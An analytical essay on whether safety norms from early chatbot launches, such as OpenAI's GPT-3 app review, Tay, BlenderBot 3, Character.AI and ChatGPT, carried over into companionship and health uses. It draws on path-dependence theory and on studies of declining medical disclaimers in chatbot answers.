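# How safety norms from early chatbot launches carried over into companionship, health and agent products

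## Safety norms, and how early choices persist

A language-model chatbot is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that answers a user's messages by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Companies released the first ones to reach a mass public, including ChatGPT in November 2022, as previews or entertainment. People now confide in similar systems as friends, ask them about symptoms and medicines, and let them send email or run code. The companies behind the early products had habits about how many mistakes to tolerate, what to check before a launch, and what to tell users. The question is whether those habits carried over into the new uses and, if so, why.

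A chatbot's error rate can stay the same while the stakes, meaning how much harm follows when it gets something wrong, rise enormously. Suppose that in one reply in a thousand, a chatbot confuses a teaspoon with a tablespoon. In a comic verse about a baker, the mistake puts too much salt in a recipe and harms nobody. When a parent asks how to measure a child's liquid medicine, the same mistake turns 5 millilitres into 15, three times the right dose. A million such dosing answers would include a thousand triple doses.

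A safety norm is a shared working rule about how much risk is acceptable and what a company must do before and after it releases a product. Three kinds matter here. Error tolerance is the rate and kind of mistakes that a company, its users or the law accept as normal. Release practice is how a company routinely tests, labels, launches, monitors and corrects a product. User expectation is what people assume when they use the product, such as that it will sometimes be wrong, that somebody has checked it, or that they would notice a bad answer themselves. None of these norms has to be written down, and a company with a strict published policy can still release products under a loose working rule. One norm can also change without the others. A company may tighten its tests while users still treat the product as a toy or, worse, users may start to trust the product before the tests justify that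 trust.

### Path dependence

Many rules last because they work, but rules can also last through path dependence, in which early events keep shaping later outcomes even after the original reasons for them have gone. The economist Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, applied the term to any sequence of economic changes in which remote events, including accidents, have an important influence on the outcome. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, worried that loose uses of the term mean little more than that history matters. He limited it to processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely and the path becomes harder to leave. His narrower sense is more useful for chatbots because evidence can count against it.

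The standard model is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each turn, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. With *r* red and *b* blue balls in the urn, the chance of drawing red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). That chance starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one red, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three. The first three draws are all red one time in four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4). After that start, red ends up with the larger long-run share in 15 cases out of 16.

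Before the first draw, every long-run share of red between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. The first draw moves the share of red from 50 per cent to 67 or 33. Once the urn holds 80 red balls and 20 blue, drawing a blue moves the share only from 80 per cent to about 79. The lead also becomes harder to undo. Restoring even odds takes three extra blue balls after three red draws, and sixty when the urn holds 80 red and 20 blue.

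This simple urn preserves an early lead without widening it, since on average a colour's future share equals its present one. In the stronger version David had in mind for the typewriter market, if returns increase without limit, one colour's share is certain to reach 100 per cent, although nobody can know beforehand which colour. W. Brian Arthur (1989) worked out the economic counterpart in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. When each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can lock an economy in to one that is not necessarily efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily shift it.

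David's own example was the keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from clashing, and mechanics at Remington largely finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. The United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. By the mid-1890s better engineering was removing the problem of clashing typebars, and some rival machines had no typebars at all. Several rivals had a more sensible keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Their makers still began offering QWERTY between 1895 and 1905, because typists had already learned to touch-type on it and a manufacturer could rearrange a machine far more cheaply than an employer could retrain a person.

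David also argued that the industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard, which economists still dispute. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame his article for fixing two misconceptions in many readers' minds. The layout's persistence is easier to accept than his claim that it was the wrong choice, since a layout can outlast its first purpose without being worse than the alternatives.

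David's (1994) *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* extends the argument from hardware, such as keyboards, to habits that people share, such as norms. It argues that past experience gives people mutually consistent expectations, which let them coordinate with nobody in charge. Pierson borrows from Arthur four sources of increasing returns (set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations), and a safety norm might acquire each of them. A company that has built its tests around exam questions and offensive language has already paid the set-up costs, and its staff get quicker at running those tests. Customers and journalists coordinate by comparing products on the same scores, and every company plans its launches around when it expects its rivals to launch. These are reasons to suspect path dependence in the chatbot industry, but they do not establish it.

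### When persistence is a mistake

Even if a norm from 2022 persisted for reasons of this kind, it might have done no damage. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis criticized writers on path dependence for drawing alarming conclusions from harmless examples, and they distinguished three degrees of path dependence to prevent this.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when a man parts his hair on the left one morning and keeps doing so for the rest of his life. In the second degree, people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known when they made it that it would turn out badly. Only the third degree involves an avoidable mistake, because somebody knew, or could have found out, that a better option was available and worth the effort, and people stayed on the worse path anyway.

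Liebowitz and Margolis think such mistakes are rare, and they argue this using a numerical example of Arthur's. The first person to adopt technology A gets a payoff of 10, and the first to adopt B gets 4. On one reading of the numbers, B gives everyone a higher payoff once more than thirty people have adopted it, but if each newcomer considers only the current payoff, they all choose A and B never reaches that point. This is an avoidable error only if someone knows the later payoffs, and anyone who does has a chance to make money by buying the rights to B cheaply and subsidising its first users. Their main historical case also supports this view. Sony had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years with Betamax. Its rivals' VHS format offered longer recording times, which buyers wanted and could easily see, and it was outselling Betamax within months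 of its American launch in 1977, despite Sony's head start.

Pierson accepts that this argument has some force for products, but replies that it has little bearing on institutions. Nobody can patent a good rule or raise venture capital against the benefits it brings to everyone else. Safety norms for chatbots fall between the two cases. A company can sell a more careful product, but the reward for care is weaker than the reward for recording time was, because buyers can see how long a tape runs but can't easily see how often a chatbot gets a dose wrong. Some of the benefit also goes to competitors, for instance when one company publishes its failures and the others learn from them.

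The degree of an error can also change over time, depending largely on what the company knew, when it knew it, and how burdensome a change would have been. A company that launched a chatbot as a novelty in 2022 without foreseeing that parents would ask it about medicine made, at worst, a second-degree error. The error became third-degree if the company later learned that parents were asking, could have tightened its rules without creating a burden as great as the harm, and left them unchanged.

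### Imprinting and the normalization of deviance

Organisational imprinting is often confused with path dependence. The idea goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that organisations founded in the same period tend to share a structure and keep it long afterwards. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik described imprinting as a process in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them when the surroundings change. Imprinting needs no feedback from other adopters. A company might go on shipping fast because in its first year it hired people who ship fast, whatever the rest of the industry does. A company founded later, in different conditions, would take on different features.

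The normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safe practice because no disaster has yet followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through their joints. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

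The official inquiry gave the impression that managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan expected to write about misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how, more than a year into the work, she checked the three most controversial rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. She concluded that the accident came from mistake, not misconduct. Engineers had known about O-ring damage for years, and Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why it stopped alarming them. The signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none. Some were weak, because they came from such unusual circumstances that nobody expected a repeat. Others arrived so often that they came to look like the machine working as predicted. Each decision to fly then served as evidence for the next, and senior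 reviewers got their information from the same engineers who had already judged the risk acceptable. Vaughan calls this last problem structural secrecy, because the organisation's layers obscured how serious the fault was even though nobody hid anything.

Normalization requires people to drift away from an existing standard. Path dependence does not, since an industry can lock in a good rule or a loose rule that never replaced a stricter one. A company that never had a clinical standard of accuracy has not departed from one by answering dosing questions casually, however dangerous the answers are. Vaughan's concept fits only where the record shows that people recognised a fault, lived with it, and took the lack of a disaster as reassurance.

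In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of accepting damage from falling foam, and investigators found nearly the same organisational causes as before. A norm seems to have survived a catastrophe and a round of reforms, but Vaughan also points out that the White House and Congress kept making budget decisions that undid some of those reforms. Because the old pressures returned along with the old habits, this case alone cannot show which of them caused the second loss.

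### Present incentives, and three tests

The same ambiguity applies to chatbots, since companies may keep a loose norm simply because it is profitable today. Testing costs money and delays launches, many customers prefer an answer to a refusal, and a mistake that never reaches a court may cost the company very little. If so, the launches of 2022 don't explain the norm, and a company founded tomorrow would adopt the same one. Pierson calls such explanations functionalist because they explain an arrangement by the purpose it serves. He considers them a decent source of hypotheses but warns that the arrangement may have begun by accident, or for a reason that no longer applies, so researchers "have to go back and look".

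The two accounts overlap. A typewriter maker who added a QWERTY option in 1900 was responding to a present incentive, the number of typists who knew QWERTY, but that incentive existed only because of what Remington had done in the 1870s. The disagreement is therefore over whether today's incentives would be the same if the early chatbot launches had gone differently. Three tests help answer that question, though none is conclusive alone.

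One test is whether a norm outlives its original reason, which requires identifying that reason and showing that it no longer applies. If a company tolerated errors because its chatbot wrote poems, and tolerates them at the same rate now that the chatbot discusses medicines, the original reason has lapsed. This supports the historical account only if no new reason has replaced the old one. For example, a warning label first added to admit that a product was unfinished may survive because lawyers find it useful.

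Another check is whether newcomers without that history also adopt the norm. The makers of typebar-free machines did, which suggests that the whole system of machines and typists sustained the norm, rather than any one firm's past. If imprinting were the cause, old firms would keep the habit and new ones would not adopt it. But the rival explanation also predicts that newcomers will conform, since they face the same costs and customers as everyone else. The more informative cases are therefore newcomers that copy the norm despite having different incentives, such as a hospital supplier or a publicly funded service.

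The last test is how quickly and how much the norm changes when incentives change. If present incentives alone explain the norm, a new law or a costly lawsuit should bring a prompt and roughly proportionate change. Under path dependence, the norm should lag, or hold until the push is large enough to make switching worthwhile. Pierson notes, however, that governments can sometimes get everyone to switch at once, as Britain's did with the metric system, when the main obstacle is coordination.

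The direction of a change can mislead too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's concept to AI laboratories. It suggests reading successive versions of the companies' safety policies and treating revisions that follow new safety information as signs of learning, and revisions that follow competitors' moves as signs of normalization. This is a sensible way to tell learning from normalization, but it is much less useful for telling normalization from present incentives, because the incentive account would also predict that a company loosens its rules the week after a rival's launch.

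## The rules before ChatGPT and the launches of 2022

Safety norms were looser in 2022 than when OpenAI began selling access to its language models in 2020. At that time, customers could not release a product to the public until OpenAI's staff had reviewed it. OpenAI dropped that requirement in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before it launched ChatGPT. Any account of which norms persisted after 2022 therefore also has to explain why the review requirement ended.

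### Permission before launch

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, its main language model at the time, through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI (2020) gave this as one reason for not publishing the model itself. Once developers had built an application, they had to pass a "production review". Staff asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who would use it.

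OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Most of the remedies it suggested narrowed the product, such as keeping it to set topics, capping the length of its replies, restricting who could use it, or having a person check the output. By that standard, a chatbot that would talk to anyone about anything was close to the riskiest kind of application, while one that only answered questions about parcel deliveries raised little concern.

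Developers applied for approval on a form. OpenAI wanted a short video of each feature, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, and a description of the safeguards. It usually replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information. By March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), the company reviewed all of them and had set its content filter to err on the side of caution, even though this meant more false alarms.

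This review was light by the standards of medicine or aviation. A two-minute video can show that a bot handles one rude message, but not how often it gets a dose wrong. Still, the review came before the launch, and someone other than the developer decided whether the product passed.

OpenAI was strictest with chatbots. In *Safety guidance*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who appeared to be OpenAI staff called open-ended chatbots "a disallowed use case". But according to the written guidelines, as developers quoted them there, OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots that kept strictly to a few topics. It held general friendship bots to a "very high bar" and banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual ones. Developers were advised that open-ended conversation was too risky because people might become attached to the bot, misuse it, or bring it medical and legal questions.

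Some developers found these rules arbitrary. One complained in another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, and received an extract from OpenAI's documentation on risk in reply. The first risk it listed was false information, such as a wrong answer to someone asking whether they were having a medical emergency. It also listed distress, including replies that encourage self-harm, and physical damage by systems connected to machinery. OpenAI had therefore described early versions of the risks of companionship, health advice and automated action before ChatGPT existed.

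OpenAI had foreseen these harms in general terms, which matters for placing any later mistake on Liebowitz and Margolis's scale. This doesn't show that the benefits of its old rule outweighed the drawbacks, because a company can foresee a harm without knowing how common it will be.

OpenAI enforced the rule. In 2020 the game designer Jason Rohrer used GPT-3 to build Samantha, a warm and curious chatbot that people could customise. One man turned it into an imitation of his dead fiancée. After a newspaper told that man's story, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that OpenAI instead raised concerns that people could train the bot to be racist or overtly sexual. The company told him to restrict the project or shut it down, and Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that it also wanted him to install an automated monitoring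 tool. He refused, and in September 2021 OpenAI began cutting off his access to GPT-3.

Rohrer thought the idea that such chatbots could be dangerous was "laughable", because consenting adults can choose to talk to an AI for their own purposes. A developer on the forum suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI banned romance to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI stepped in only days after the article appeared, which fits that explanation, but Rohrer's request for more capacity would also have drawn its attention. Either way, Samantha had reached the public without the controls OpenAI later demanded, so the review was less strict in practice than on paper.

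### How the review ended

OpenAI loosened its controls on developers in steps. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list for GPT-3, crediting better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications before they went live. From 25 October 2022, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. Under the replacement form, they could launch immediately if they also sent an identifier for each end user. On 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications at all.

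In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer recalled long delays under the old system and said that developers would now assess themselves and launch at their own risk. Another worried about spending months on an app and then learning that he had misread the rules.

OpenAI said it ended registration because automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively while reducing "up-front friction", according to a developer who quoted the company in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. There is some evidence that OpenAI reached this view by watching real use, which showed that an earlier rule was aimed at the wrong danger. The company had at first capped the length of GPT-3's output because it feared long pieces of disinformation. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that a pilot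 study then found the caps had little effect on policy violations. By then, the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be so common, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies.

However, all of this evidence is about misuse, meaning users breaking the rules. A lonely person who grows attached to a chatbot breaks no rule, and neither does a parent who believes a wrong dose it gives, so monitoring for policy violations would probably miss both. The old review had at least required someone to ask who the users were and how risky the application was, whatever the users' intentions.

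OpenAI had told outside developers that open-ended chatbots were too risky to allow without tight controls, and then released one itself to anyone who signed up. The dates alone cannot show that it abolished the rule in order to launch ChatGPT. The review applied to other companies' products, and OpenAI could watch its own chatbot more closely than a customer's. This is also not a clear case of the normalization of deviance, because OpenAI changed its rule openly and gave reasons, rather than drifting away from it.

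Many restrictions continued in another form. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), a product that simulated another person needed either that person's consent or a clear label such as "simulated", with an exception for historical public figures. A label could now partly replace the review done in Rohrer's time. By October 2025, OpenAI prohibited tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) clarified the requirements for high-stakes uses and the protections for children and teenagers. The approval requirements it listed were for national security, law enforcement and intermediaries that provide access to OpenAI's models.

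The data company Databricks has a rule much like OpenAI's old one on open-ended chat. It tells customers who build chat applications on OpenAI's models to keep them "grounded or topical", so that users cannot ask the model whatever they like. Such a limit was evidently still workable for some businesses.

### Entertainment first

Microsoft launched Tay, a public chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, aiming it at Americans aged 18 to 24. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reproduces the official description, which presented Tay both as research on conversational understanding and as something "designed to engage and entertain". Microsoft also told people that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it.

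Users soon got Tay to post racist and abusive tweets, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. In a mild first statement, quoted by Fortune (2016), the company said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and that it was making adjustments. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that by Friday, two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, was "deeply sorry". The damage was real but limited to offence and embarrassment, and people had little reason to rely on Tay for advice.

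Microsoft already had evidence that people could take a playful chatbot more seriously than that. It had released XiaoIce, a similar bot, in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese people messaged it every day. They often turned to it when they were heartbroken, had lost a job or felt low, and often told it they loved it.

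Meta was more careful with BlenderBot 3, which it opened only to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users had to tick a box acknowledging that the bot was "for research and entertainment only" and was likely to make untrue or offensive statements, according to Malwarebytes' *Now it’s BlenderBot’s turn to make shocking, inappropriate, and untrue remarks* (2022). They also had to agree not to provoke it into being offensive. Meta warned them in another notice not to rely on the bot for factual information, including medical, legal or financial advice, as quoted in Uproxx's *Did Meta learn nothing from the failed Tay experiment?* (2022).

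BlenderBot 3 began producing offensive remarks, some of them antisemitic, almost as soon as it was available. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reported Meta's argument that controlled studies could not anticipate everything people would say to a chatbot, and that public demonstrations were needed before such systems could become products. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the first few days of feedback covered 260,000 of the bot's messages, of which users had flagged 0.11 per cent (roughly 290) as inappropriate and 1.36 per cent (roughly 3,500) as nonsensical.

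Those rates, which look low, include only the problems that users noticed and took the trouble to report. Anybody can recognise a slur, but a fluent false statement about a medicine looks fine to someone who doesn't know the answer, and people who ask usually don't. User flags therefore measure offensiveness reasonably well but accuracy poorly. That may have been good enough for a demonstration that nobody was supposed to rely on.

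Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, took the entertainment label furthest. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built chatbots at Google, and Character.AI let users talk with invented characters. A year later, in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), Shazeer gave the plainest statement of the reasoning behind these launches. He said that launching a doctor would be much slower because a company would have to be extremely careful not to give false information, but that it could launch a friend fast: "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature."

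The interviewer contrasted this with the standard people apply to self-driving cars, and Shazeer asked in reply what standard they apply to a comic book. He also argued that language models could talk about everything but weren't reliably right about any one thing, so it made sense to start with a product that needed breadth and where making things up was acceptable. He thought a company with a narrower product would be tempted to write special rules that would not carry over to other uses. He also wanted to push the technology ahead immediately instead of waiting five years until "we solve all the problems".

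This argument is persuasive about false information, but it ignores other kinds of error. A fantasy character who gets the date of a battle wrong harms nobody, and a company that can learn from its mistakes has good reason to start where they do little harm. But in the same interview Shazeer spoke of billions of lonely people and of how important it was that the product feel human, and the interviewer put average use at about two hours a day. People don't confide in comic books or get replies from them. OpenAI's old guidelines had set a very high bar for friendship bots, partly because of what people might come to feel about them. The two companies disagreed about whether companionship was a low-stakes use, and the question became much more practical as Character.AI grew.

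### ChatGPT as research

According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), ChatGPT began in early 2022 as a way to improve OpenAI's language models, since conversation would provide constant feedback on whether a model had done what the user wanted. The first testers were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for professionals in particular fields but struggled, partly because it lacked the right training data. It returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort.

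OpenAI and Character.AI built similar products for different reasons. Shazeer avoided specialist chatbots because they would demand too much care, while OpenAI tried to build them and found that it could not easily make them work. For both, a general chatbot was easier to release than one that had to be good at something in particular. People could still ask it specialist questions. Kahn notes that within a day of ChatGPT's launch, a Stanford dermatologist who studied medical uses of AI was asking it about medicine. She was presumably testing it, but members of the public could ask the same questions.

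OpenAI deliberately kept the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 modest. In posts collected by Simon Willison (2025), chief executive Sam Altman called it "an early demo" with many limitations and "very much a research release". Willison also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as recalling that "None of us were like, 'This is really useful.'" Inside the company it was called a "low-key research preview", a phrase employees later printed on laptop stickers. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), many staff who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened.

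Some of those who knew about the launch beforehand bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it passed a million in five days. Altman said in January 2023 that he had expected about a tenth of the attention it got. These low expectations suggest that OpenAI chose the label sincerely. They also mean that any level of error OpenAI had been willing to accept was for a far smaller audience than ChatGPT attracted.

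OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. It was raising money, although it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. Documents he saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a loss of about $545 million. The success of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made the field more competitive. In mid-January OpenAI opened a waiting list for a paid version of ChatGPT, and it was forecasting $200 million in revenue for 2023. Altman was still telling audiences that systems like ChatGPT were "impressive but not robust", and that anyone who used one a hundred times would see its weaknesses.

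Tay and BlenderBot 3 had been presented as both entertainment and research, two labels that excuse mistakes for different reasons. When developers call a chatbot entertainment, they imply that invention is part of the product, so there may be nothing to correct. That excuse fails when users start to take the answers, or the relationship, seriously. Developers who call a chatbot research admit that false answers are faults, but ask users to tolerate them for a while so that the developers can learn. This becomes harder to justify once people pay for the product and depend on it, and OpenAI began moving towards charging for ChatGPT within about seven weeks of its launch.

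### What else the companies could have done

Google chose not to release an early chatbot. Shazeer said that De Freitas had built it there in 2019 or 2020, that the team moved it onto very large models, and that it became a sensation among employees. He said large companies saw "too much brand risk" in launching anything fun, and he and De Freitas left to start their own company. Shazeer is a single source, and not a neutral one, since he was explaining why he left. If he was right, Google was protecting its brand rather than its users, though in this case both aims led to the same decision.

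He puts more weight on present incentives than on inherited habit. Google had to protect a search business with more than 90 per cent of the market, while OpenAI had very little revenue to lose. Size alone cannot explain the companies' choices, though, because Microsoft and Meta were also large and well known, and both released chatbots that embarrassed them. After ChatGPT appeared, Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", since staying out of the market now carried its own risk.

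Companies had options between holding a chatbot back and giving it to everyone. OpenAI had first released GPT-3 and its successor models, InstructGPT, to small groups of users, and in March 2022 it still listed this practice among its ways of reducing risk. Meta had limited BlenderBot 3 to adults in one country. OpenAI could also have limited ChatGPT to a few subjects, as it had required its customers to do with their chatbots, but that would have removed much of its appeal.

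## Warnings that the chatbot may be wrong

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT may be wrong instead of limiting its subjects. A line beneath the text box reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes brief warnings like this as common on general-purpose chatbots, including Google's Gemini. This is a standing notice, meaning that its wording stays the same whether the user asks for a limerick or asks about chest pain.

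A standing notice works as a vague error tolerance. The company admits that some answers will be wrong and asks users to find them, but releases the product without saying how many wrong answers would be too many. If a kitchen scale is sold as accurate to one gram and is five grams out, the buyer knows it is faulty. "Can make mistakes" gives users no such test, because it is true whether a chatbot errs once in a thousand answers or in every second answer.

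*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university's own chatbot that showed its warning about false information on the login page but not in the chat.

### How harm grows while the error rate stays the same

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 2 per cent of them are wrong. If the answers are jokes, the 20,000 errors harm nobody. If they are health answers, and one error in a hundred delays urgent care, 200 people get that care late. In general:

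people harmed = *N* × *e* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of answers, *e* is the error rate and *h* is the share of errors that harm someone. The table applies this to a million answers of each kind, using invented values of *h*.

| Use | Errors that harm someone | People harmed at a 2% error rate | Highest error rate that harms no more than 2 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | none | 0 | no limit |
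| Cooking tips | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 2% |
| Health answers | 1 in 100 | 200 | 0.02% |
| Emergency advice | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 0.002% |

To keep the average harm per answer from rising, a company has to cut its error rate by the same factor as the danger of each error increases. If it accepts a 2 per cent error rate for cooking tips, and an error about health is a hundred times as likely to injure someone, it would need an error rate of 0.02 per cent on health questions. If each injury were also twice as severe, it would need 0.01 per cent.

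A company that relies on a notice hopes that users will close this gap. If users catch a share *c* of the harmful errors before acting on them, the number of people harmed falls to *N* × *e* × *h* × (1 − *c*). Reducing the number of delayed patients from 200 to 2 without improving the chatbot would require users to catch 99 per cent of the harmful errors. One answer in 5,000 contains such an error, and the notice does not show which ones.

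### Medical disclaimers inside the answers

Chatbots have also given a more pointed warning within their answers, telling users that they are talking to an AI that isn't qualified to give medical advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models included this warning. They used 500 health questions that people commonly search for online, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also used 1,500 medical images, split equally between mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin, and asked about each in a patient's words, such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

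Between February and April 2025, researchers studying medical disclaimers in AI answers submitted every item three times to each model. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025) put the number of models at 15, but the researchers' paper lists 17 for the text questions alone. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 per cent of answers to those questions from the 2022 model, 12.4 per cent from 2023 models, 7.5 per cent from 2024 models and 0.97 per cent from 2025 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 included none.

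The early part of this trend is weak evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model representing 2022, and the fitted decline of about 8 percentage points a year is based on four yearly averages. Those averages also depend heavily on which models the researchers included. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2 per cent of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5 per cent. Changes within one product are more convincing. On mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave disclaimers 11.7 per cent of the time, the August version 1.7 per cent and the November version never.

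The paper's overall figures for images, a fall in the warning rate from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025, are inconsistent with its detailed results. It reports warning rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four image models from 2025, of 26.9 per cent for mammograms, 68.8 per cent for chest X-rays and 26.0 per cent for skin. Averaging the four models' rates gives about 10 per cent, which is still a decline from 2023 but a much smaller one.

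Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's own limits as warnings, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not qualify. They also did not count any notice that a company displays in its app, because they reached the models through an API.

The results change almost completely with a broader definition. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 per cent indicated that the person should consult a professional. Grok 3, which never gave an explicit disclaimer in the earlier study, plainly told people to see a professional, sometimes urgently, in 89 per cent of its answers in this one.

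Such a referral is arguably more useful than a disclaimer, because it gives the patient something to do. The models also gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases. But three of the four usually told people to see a professional even when the reviewers had judged online advice sufficient at first, and patients may learn to skip over advice that comes with nearly every answer. The ratings are approximate, since GPT-4o did most of the scoring, including of its own answers, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate to substantial.

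Other counts vary widely. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8 per cent of 250 text answers about low back pain from newer models, but in only 28 per cent of 50 answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9 per cent of its answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1 or 2 per cent for the model's late-2024 versions on chest X-rays. The wording of the question and the definition of a disclaimer evidently affect the rate a great deal. The fall that Sharma and colleagues measured is probably real for their questions and definition, but it doesn't show that chatbots in general have stopped urging caution.

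### Whether better answers explain the decline

A company might drop disclaimers because its models have improved and no longer need them. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this, since models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The link was strongest for mammograms and not statistically significant for X-rays or skin images. However, newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. The researchers did not test the link for text questions.

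This explanation is hard to reconcile with how disclaimers varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, added a disclaimer to 80.7 per cent of its mental health answers but to only 0.3 per cent of its answers about medicines, where a wrong dose or a missed interaction can do serious harm. It was probably not reliable enough on medicines to go without a warning. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies may have been more cautious about emotionally sensitive subjects. The image results are more reassuring, because models gave disclaimers more often when the scan showed something serious.

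*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tests more directly whether disclaimers reflect doubtful answers, though with only ten invented cases. If they did, disclaimers should have been most common in the cases where answers were most often harmful. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no such relationship.

Even a gain in accuracy might not justify removing the warning. If the error rate halved from 2 per cent to 1, but users who previously caught half of the harmful errors now trusted the chatbot and caught none, the number of people harmed would stay the same.

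Companies may also have dropped the warnings to compete for users. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so use the chatbots more. He added that if companies leave the judging to users, "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice." He was not speaking from inside knowledge. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot tell which design changes caused the decline, because companies do not publish them.

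Where explicit disclaimers have declined, companies have dropped the warning that interrupts an answer and kept the one that users can easily ignore. If companies kept warnings out of habit, both kinds should have lasted. xAI, whose earliest model in the study dates from 2023, ended up with a disclaimer rate of zero, as OpenAI did. These findings fit present incentives better than path dependence, although firms that copy one another would produce much the same result.

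### Whether warnings change what people do

A warning could make people doubt an answer, check it, or avoid relying on it, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) used this distinction to review the research and found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

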